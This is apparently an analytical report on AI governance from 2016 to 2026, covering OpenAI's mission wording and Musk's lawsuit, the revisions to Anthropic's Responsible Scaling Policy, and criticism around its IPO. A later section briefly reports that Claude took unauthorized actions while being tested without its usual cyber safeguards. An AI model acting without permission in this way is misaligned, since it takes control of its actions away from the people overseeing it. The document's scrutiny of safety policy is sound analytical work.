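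### The mission statement in nine tax filings

Gioino compared the descriptions of OpenAI's mission in all nine of its annual tax filings. Gioino counts six changes, but the article lists six versions, so the description changed five times.

| Filing for | What the wording said or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 and 2019 | The promise to share plans openly disappears |
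| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself develop and deploy safe AI |
| 2022 and 2023 | OpenAI will build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | The mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The last version of the mission statement attracted attention because it doesn't mention safety. Ebrahim, who first noticed the omission, thought it showed that OpenAI was putting profit above the safety of its products. OpenAI had already addressed its changes of wording when it announced the restructuring, writing that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". OpenAI still discusses safety when it explains the mission on its website.

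The history of the wording supports OpenAI on this point. The word "safely" appears only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although OpenAI promised "safe" AI in earlier ones. The short version of the mission statement is also older than the restructuring. The directors who dismissed Altman used almost the same words in their announcement, and nobody accuses them of putting profit first. Ebrahim's more practical worry is that it is harder to hold a board to a goal its mission doesn't mention. The attorneys general's conditions reduce that problem because they name safety.

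The 2024 version also dropped the outdated claim that OpenAI had no need to generate a financial return. The 2021 change attracted less notice but is more informative about OpenAI's theory of change. A group that aims to help the world build safe AI can succeed when someone else builds it, as the Charter's promise to assist a rival implied, but a group that aims to build it itself has less reason to stand aside.

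### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in August 2024, arguing that he had given about $38 million on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that Altman and Brockman had broken this charitable trust. He asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the for-profit company, according to Michigan Public (2026).

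The case made damaging documents public. In November 2017, shortly after he and Altman assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to it. "If three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie," he added. (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one.

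Brockman's notes make it less likely that the founders turned to investors only because computing was expensive. At least one founder also thought about becoming rich. But the notes record that Brockman wanted to escape Musk's control, and the 2017 cost estimates were real.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop the restructuring while Musk's lawsuit was pending. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up". In January 2026 she let the main claims go to trial. She ruled that a donor could sue to enforce the terms of a gift, even one made through an intermediary, and left a jury to decide when Musk should have known about the change.

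The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors unanimously rejected the case after less than two hours of deliberation, finding that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, the claim that the defendants had unfairly profited from his gifts. Each period began when he discovered the facts or should have. He filed on August 5, 2024, so the first claim was too late if its period began before August 5, 2021, and the second if its period began before August 5, 2022.

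OpenAI could point to earlier evidence that Musk knew it was changing. Altman had sent him a draft of the for-profit company's terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that its disclosures had hidden how large the profit cap was and how many assets had left the nonprofit. He said he understood the full extent of the change only after Microsoft's 2023 investment.

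The verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Chakraborty reports in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the jurors found both claims too late and, following the form's instructions, skipped the remaining questions. They therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, whether Microsoft had helped, or whether, as OpenAI argued, Musk's own conduct should disqualify him.

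OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the decision was substantive, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He was partly right, because the jury rejected Musk's account of when he learned the truth, which makes it harder to see him as a donor from whom OpenAI hid the truth until 2023. But Musk's knowing earlier would not show that OpenAI kept its promise, and the verdict does not support Savitt's further claim that OpenAI has remained true to its mission.

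Time limits like these are especially a problem when an organization changes gradually. A donor who sued OpenAI in 2019 would have had to argue that a capped-profit company under a nonprofit's control already betrayed the mission, which many people would have found premature. By 2025 the argument was easier, but a court could say that the donor had known about the first steps for six years. The attorneys general were in a better position to act in 2025, and they chose to negotiate.

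The jury's role was only advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, according to a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so the appeal would depend on the judge's own ruling about when Musk should have known.

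## 2023 to 2026: Anthropic adopts and then drops a commitment to pause

Anthropic made its most disputed change on February 24, 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with a version that no longer committed it to stop developing a model it could not make safe. In November it announced that its research had reached a level at which the old policy would have required security that Anthropic did not have. Three weeks later it slowed down, even though it had dropped the commitment to stop.

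### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, required the company to have matching safeguards in place if a model became able to do something dangerous enough, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger defenses against people tricking a model into giving dangerous help and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it did not know what models several generations away would be able to do.

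Anthropic was supposed to pause if its safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until it could keep the risks acceptable. The analysis appeared on the blog of GovAI, a research group that studies how to govern AI.

The timing of the tests mattered because a model might cross a threshold between two of them. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The tests were meant to give a warning once a model was within a sixfold increase of the threshold. A model that needed slightly more than a sixfold increase to become dangerous would not trigger the warning. By the next test, after a fourfold increase, it would need only about another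 1.5-fold increase, so the warning would come before it crossed the threshold. This schedule works only if abilities grow smoothly and the tests measure them well.

Anthropic found the procedure hard to follow. Its review of the first year (Anthropic 2026) lists one round of tests that ended three days late, some tests that lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and one area where the tests could not establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had done much harm. It also concluded that requiring tests every three months had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, which is close to what Merton said happens when officials treat a rule as absolute. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

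### The escape clause

The promise to pause always had an exception in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help stop it.

Version 2.0 made the exception much wider by no longer requiring a malicious rival or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

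By the end of 2024, the pause was conditional on what competitors did. This condition appeared in the footnotes, but most people seem to have missed it, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

Two smaller revisions followed. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help a state's weapons program and split the threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on theft, from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made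 it just before activating ASL-3 for the first time that same month.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own plan

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) set out the theory of change behind the original policy. It had four parts.

- *Pressure inside the company.* If staff could not launch a model without certain safeguards, they would build the safeguards faster.
- *Imitation.* Competitors would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or laws.
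- *Consensus at the thresholds.* When a model crossed one, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- *Government help with the hardest levels.* Anthropic expected that it could not meet some later requirements alone. It hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would coordinate.

Anthropic judged that the internal pressure had worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, agreed that Anthropic would not have resisted misuse so well without the RSP. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made it hard for them to refuse. But he was unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

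Anthropic also succeeded in getting other companies to imitate its policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because the British government was also pressing companies to publish such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, though these laws draw more on the idea of having a policy than on the idea of pausing.

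The hope for consensus failed because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It could not argue convincingly that the risk was either low or high, because its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing a written test does not show that a model can guide an amateur through the practical work of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials are also slow, so if one takes nine months and a new model appears every three, the results describe a model three generations old.

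Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It applied the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof, but a company that says it is unsure gives a legislature little reason to restrict a whole industry. In biology, at least, there was no fairly sharp threshold like the one the original plan had assumed, which a model would cross early enough for governments to respond and late enough for the evidence to convince them.

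Government help did not come either. Anthropic wrote that politicians had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level. As an example of a requirement it could not meet alone, it cited SL5, the highest of five security levels for protecting model weights defined by the research organization RAND. SL5 would stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND described it as "currently not possible".

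The example makes the old policy look less achievable than it was. The RAND quotation is about SL5, while the standard that Williams and Freund say Anthropic moved out of its own commitments was roughly SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky thought Anthropic had no plausible way to stop state-backed attackers within about two years unless it paused development, perhaps for years, or slowed so much that the effect was the same. The old policy already prescribed a pause when safeguards were late, so his claim is about what Anthropic would have to give up to comply.

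### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that the total danger depends on every developer, and that if one pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark PC Gamer reprinted.

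| Subject | Up to version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Implied pause in training and release | No general commitment; delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against state-backed theft | Anthropic's own commitment at higher thresholds | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI research threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, then a higher one for dramatic acceleration | Only one: two years of progress in one year |
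| Argument that a model past the AI research threshold is safe | Anthropic must produce it | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | ASL-3 | ASL-3, whatever competitors do |
| Plans | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, with no penalty for missing them |
| Public reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

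Anthropic withdrew promises about future safeguards but did not weaken any already in use. It also now promises to tell the public more. In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to state how much danger remains after the safeguards and why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If its reason for going ahead is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) both have to approve the report.

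The two remaining commitments to delay are narrow. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, it will also hold back its own until its safeguards are as good. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic has three close rivals, two of them careful and one secretive, which is roughly how the industry looks most of the time. In that case Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and it can't show that all three rivals are careful.

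Williams and Freund point out that the old policy was also conditional but had a stricter default. Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knew everything about its rivals, the two policies would often lead to the same safeguards. But when it doesn't know how well a rival protects its models, the new policy leaves the weaker safeguards in place, whereas the old one kept the strong ones.

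On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this AI research threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, but not to pause. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which served part of the same purpose.

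### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky, who had helped the evaluation group METR devise the idea of such policies in 2023, began pushing for a rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared. He said he mainly wanted to correct what he saw as mistakes in the design, a somewhat different reason from the company's. He already knew that regulation was lacking, and he did not think current models were very dangerous.

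One mistake was the incentive the policy gave to people assessing models. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, Anthropic would have to slow down or stop, which could do it enormous damage. Karnofsky expected the public to gain little from this, because outsiders would find the evidence ambiguous. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable judgment, but he did not want its honesty to depend on resisting that pressure every few months.

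His other main argument was that impossible goals motivate people badly. Defending against misuse under ASL-3 was hard but achievable, and staff worked on it urgently. ASL-4 was so far out of reach that they could only try approaches unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He compared the staff to a runner, who goes faster when trying for a personal record than for a world record. He also worried that the old goals had done some harm by drawing people away from routine security to protect model weights.

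He also doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would alarm anyone. He thought it would make the company look deluded and help competitors raise money and hire. Governments might listen more to a company that asks for a slowdown while it is winning. He accepted that pausing alone could be right in some future situation, but did not think anyone could describe that situation well enough in advance to promise a pause.

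Anthropic could have kept the old text and used the escape clause when the time came. Karnofsky rejected this because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and because he expected little public reaction when Anthropic used the clause. Other companies would then learn that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought it more honest to admit early that no frontier developer would stop for long because of a voluntary policy.

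### What critics objected to

Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had told people the opposite for years. One critic counted more than a dozen conversations in which employees described the RSP as binding. The critic had prompted some of these by accusing Anthropic of breaking its reported promise not to advance the frontier. The employees answered that the earlier promise had been vague, whereas the RSP was explicit and people should hold the company to it. Other critics said people had chosen jobs partly because of the commitment to pause.

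Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. He doubted that many people had relied on it, because he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also said he would always have expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. His own account had been fairly consistent, since he and METR had written about escape clauses in 2023. But the first RSP described an exception for extreme emergencies and did not suggest that ordinary competition would qualify.

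Some critics thought the policy's if-then form had never meant much if Anthropic could remove the commitment to pause. An Anthropic researcher had defended the policy in 2023 by pointing out that it stated exactly when the company would pause. The text did state this, but in the end a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea. Karnofsky answered that the change had taken him a year of effort, so the company could hardly make such a change whenever it liked.

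Another objection to Anthropic's argument about rivals is that whether a company is responsible depends on what it does. If it matches a reckless competitor's speed to avoid losing influence, it becomes less responsible, and there is less reason to want it at the front. Considering only one company's share of the danger also lets every company proceed. If five developers each add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, they add 10 points together, yet each can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the others.

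Karnofsky's strongest point is about incentives, but it does not settle whether Anthropic had to drop the pause. A company tempted to misjudge its own models can remove the penalty for judging them honestly, or it can let someone else judge them. Anthropic mostly removed the penalty. Version 3.0 required outside review only for models past the AI research threshold, and only if the company had cut important information from the public report. Karnofsky said this was because few qualified reviewers were independent of Anthropic and the practice was untested. He wanted to start reviews sooner than the policy required, and Anthropic did so.

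The change also weakened laws that Anthropic counts among its successes. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European code of practice relies on each company's own criteria for acceptable risk. Such laws are only as strict as the company's own policy, and Anthropic's policy no longer required it to pause.

### GovAI's verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so losing the commitment mattered less to them than to other critics. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the last, because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

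They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but a Risk Report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing its most capable models, without giving up much. And if regulation was the only solution, they thought Anthropic should be lobbying harder for it.

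The post gives its authors' views, and GovAI itself took no position. The post's conclusion depends on how likely a reader thinks a real pause was. A reader who gave it a 5% chance loses little and gains regular reports, but one who gave it 50% loses a great deal.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's rivals had already made their safeguards depend on each other's. OpenAI's revised April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to confirm first that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

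Google DeepMind went further in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Version 3.0 of the RSP, which came a year later, has much the same structure.

OpenAI's clause is in one way stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause, because it requires a rival to have released something, which outsiders can see. Anthropic needed only to believe that a rival was about to cross a threshold. But if Anthropic loosens its safeguards because of OpenAI, OpenAI may cite Anthropic's next release as a reason to loosen its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this cycle, but two companies cannot each be more protective than the other.

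### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, mainly to refine the AI research threshold. Under version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one. Readers asked whether that meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 clarified that it meant doubling progress and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

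The latest edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), took effect on July 8. In its example of doubled progress, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress to half its best historical rate, but AI brings it back up to that rate. AI has doubled the pace, but progress is no faster than before the shortage, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway recursive self-improvement, and it considers a steady pace weak evidence of that.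 The threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Some of the other changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. Version 3.2, in late April, let the LTBT order an outside review of a Risk Report and approve reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, narrowed the threshold for new biological weapons to models that could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to say so when it cuts something from a public report, but only 200 employees now have to receive the complete text, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) last updated its page on the policy, on December 2.

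Anthropic has met at least some of its Roadmap goals. One was to build an internal system by January 2027 that would find ways around its biological safeguards as effectively as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished the work in October, after comparing the system with the outsiders' findings from April to September. The goal was specific and had a deadline, so meeting it supports Karnofsky's view that such goals get work done, although Anthropic graded the result itself.

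### The threshold and the slowdown

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), having seen a private version of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic had the right to cut confidential information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts.

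Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amended prospectus for its share sale, in which Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. It did not think any current model had met the threshold. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic concluded that the new model had not met the threshold but called that conclusion uncertain.

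This looks like good evidence for Karnofsky's argument. With no pause attached, Anthropic declared that a dangerous threshold had been crossed before it had a model that clearly crossed it. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and securities law punishes companies that hide important risks from investors. Anthropic might have made the declaration just as early under the old policy, though the attached pause would have given it much more to lose.

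In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. OpenAI argued that no single company should make such decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August, OpenAI tightened its practices because its model Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". Weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described incidents in which Claude acted without permission while being tested without its usual cyber safeguards. Version 3.0 of the RSP had removed the policy's references to cyber operations without explaining why.

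On November 30 Amodei went further, announcing that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November until January, a delay of six weeks or more, to improve its security first (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In the essay announcing this, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that developers had to slow down. He proposed laws including a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a frontier model.

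Anthropic slowed down alone nine months after it had argued that doing so could make the world less safe. The two positions are compatible, since a six-week delay is unlikely to make a leading company lose its place, and the old policy might have required a delay of years. Under the old policy Anthropic could not continue until the safeguards were adequate, but now its leaders choose how long to wait. The slowdown also hurt Anthropic less than it might seem. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company had released Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before, and that its shares rose on news of the slowdown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a planned policy on the speed of research, which could turn a one-time choice into a rule.

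### Drift or learning?

Anthropic had stated part of the failed assumption beforehand. The escape clause shows that it had considered reckless competitors from the start and ordinary ones since October 2024. But in the 2023 policy Anthropic did not warn readers that the whole commitment depended on government action, and it published its full theory of change only when it announced that half of the theory had failed. Karnofsky had written in 2023, however, that he hoped such policies would lead to regulation.

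The evidence was partly outside Anthropic's control. The company did not choose the federal government's priorities, although its size and lobbyists gave it some influence on them. The ambiguity of the biological tests seems real, and admitting it did not make the company look good. But the central argument was a forecast about a world in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong protections. Version 3.0 notes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the commitment before competitors had forced it to choose between pausing alone and continuing.

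Anthropic added demanding thresholds in 2024 and 2025, when its models were still far from reaching them, and loosened the consequences as the models came closer. This pattern should worry people who want to believe the company. Several changes did burden Anthropic, including the new reports, the LTBT's powers over outside review and the delay in November, but all of these are easier to bear than an open-ended halt. The delay is the best evidence so far that Anthropic is learning, though it would be stronger evidence if the company had lost customers or investors as a result.

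Nobody outside the company could have refused the change. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT, which cannot veto them. Karnofsky may be right on every point, but he was proposing to release Anthropic from a promise to the public, and the people who had relied on that promise had no vote. Some of those who argued for the change had large financial interests in the company, directly or through their families, and critics were surprised at how seldom anyone mentioned this.

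## 2026: Anthropic goes public and safety groups call it a danger

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause. The day before, a group that included some of its former allies had published a statement calling the company reckless. The sale is relevant to that accusation because Anthropic owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers and so has less freedom to slow down than it had as a small research group.

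### What the company now depends on

The public offering raised about $81 billion, and seven companies privately bought another $26 billion of shares at the same time, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, including money from extra shares that the underwriting banks sold.

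Anthropic's revenue reached almost $17 billion between July and September, 12 times the figure a year earlier, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But the company had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge it would have made about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't mean the business is failing, but it does help explain why Anthropic signs long contracts.

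Those contracts commit Anthropic to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. According to Zinner, $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September. Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion of revenue in that time at the third quarter's rate, so it has to grow or spend its savings to pay these bills, even before paying its staff.

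Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale. The $117 billion brings that to roughly $248 billion, enough to cover payments at next year's level for three and a half years with no revenue. Anthropic could therefore afford to stop training new models for a year, though it might lose customers to rivals with better ones. It would still need to grow in the long run, because its savings cover little more than a quarter of what it has promised to spend.

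Several suppliers also finance Anthropic or own part of it. The table's figures come from Zinner and Rijo, the investment site inter.capital (Amazon's contract), and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Broadcom's guarantee).

| Company | What it sells to Anthropic | How it finances or owns Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud services worth about $121 billion | Owns 13.4%; has offered up to $10 billion more in financing |
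| Amazon | More than $100 billion of cloud services over ten years | Owns 14.6% |
| Broadcom | Computing equipment | Bought about $1 billion of shares; offers loans toward the rent; guarantees $29 billion of debt on chips that Anthropic leases |
| AMD | Chips | Bought $2.5 billion of shares; will provide up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic installs its chips |

Google's contract is less than 14% of the total, but Anthropic depends on Google more than that share suggests. The leased chips that Broadcom has guaranteed are Google's too, so a dispute with Google could threaten more than one contract. Google also competes with Anthropic through DeepMind.

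Anthropic also rents computers from Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. In 2016 Musk wanted OpenAI to be free to leave Microsoft at any time. Anthropic has a similar freedom to leave SpaceX, but SpaceX can also end the contract, and it has its own AI division that could use the computers.

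The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. If it failed to pay for the leased chips, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders, and Amazon and Google would lose a customer and much of the value of their shares in Anthropic. PitchBook (2026) argued that if either Amazon or Google pulled back, both Anthropic's business and its share price would suffer.

Nearly all of these suppliers' shares carry no votes, but their contracts set out when Anthropic can borrow and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that these rights don't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Suppliers may not need to, because funding terms can already give Anthropic a reason to grow quickly. AMD's money, for example, becomes available as Anthropic installs more AMD chips. Pfeffer and Salancik's point about visible compliance applies here, because a supplier can count installed chips much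 more easily than it can judge safety tests.

### How allies became critics

Nolan notes that Anthropic counted safety researchers among its closest allies for most of its five years. Some were still fairly friendly in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in large AI experiments in 2023, said in its *Statement* (2026) that Anthropic had "sounded the alarm" about recursive self-improvement. Five months later the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies".

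In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon.

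Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). The missing plan was for controlling superintelligent AI (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, but thought the risk from current models was low. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

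Coxon and Hubinger seem to have shared a threat model, but they disagreed about whether working at Anthropic reduces the danger. Hubinger spoke frankly weeks before the sale, which also counts against the idea that shares have silenced the staff.

Dario Amodei was less direct when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he believed AI could kill all humans. He replied that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. According to Soares (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Coxon rejected that interpretation almost immediately.

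### The November statement

On November 18 the Center for AI Safety organized the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could get out of control or leave a few people with too much power, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using safety as a brand to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company" and urge people to resist what they see as a reckless bid for power, excused by talk of "the greater good".

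More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include MIRI president Nate Soares, computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and former OpenAI researcher Gretchen Krueger. Oliver Hart also signed. His model with Zingales predicts that market pressure makes companies drop their social commitments.

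The signers disagree widely about AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside people who campaign to stop it. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, had called Anthropic's June warning a "bait and switch" and said that the company had shown only faster coding under human control, as Futurism reported. He could still sign in November without contradicting himself, because the signers accuse Anthropic of acting against its own warning and do not say whether the warning is correct.

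The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of people with very different views, but weak evidence about how likely its research is to end in disaster. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, made much the same point, saying that the coalition's members disagreed on nearly everything but were all worried by a company that has persuaded itself that "its own dominance is the greater good" (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Michels described nearly the same reasoning among socialists who came to treat their party as the revolution itself.

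On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." Nobody has published a survey to check this.

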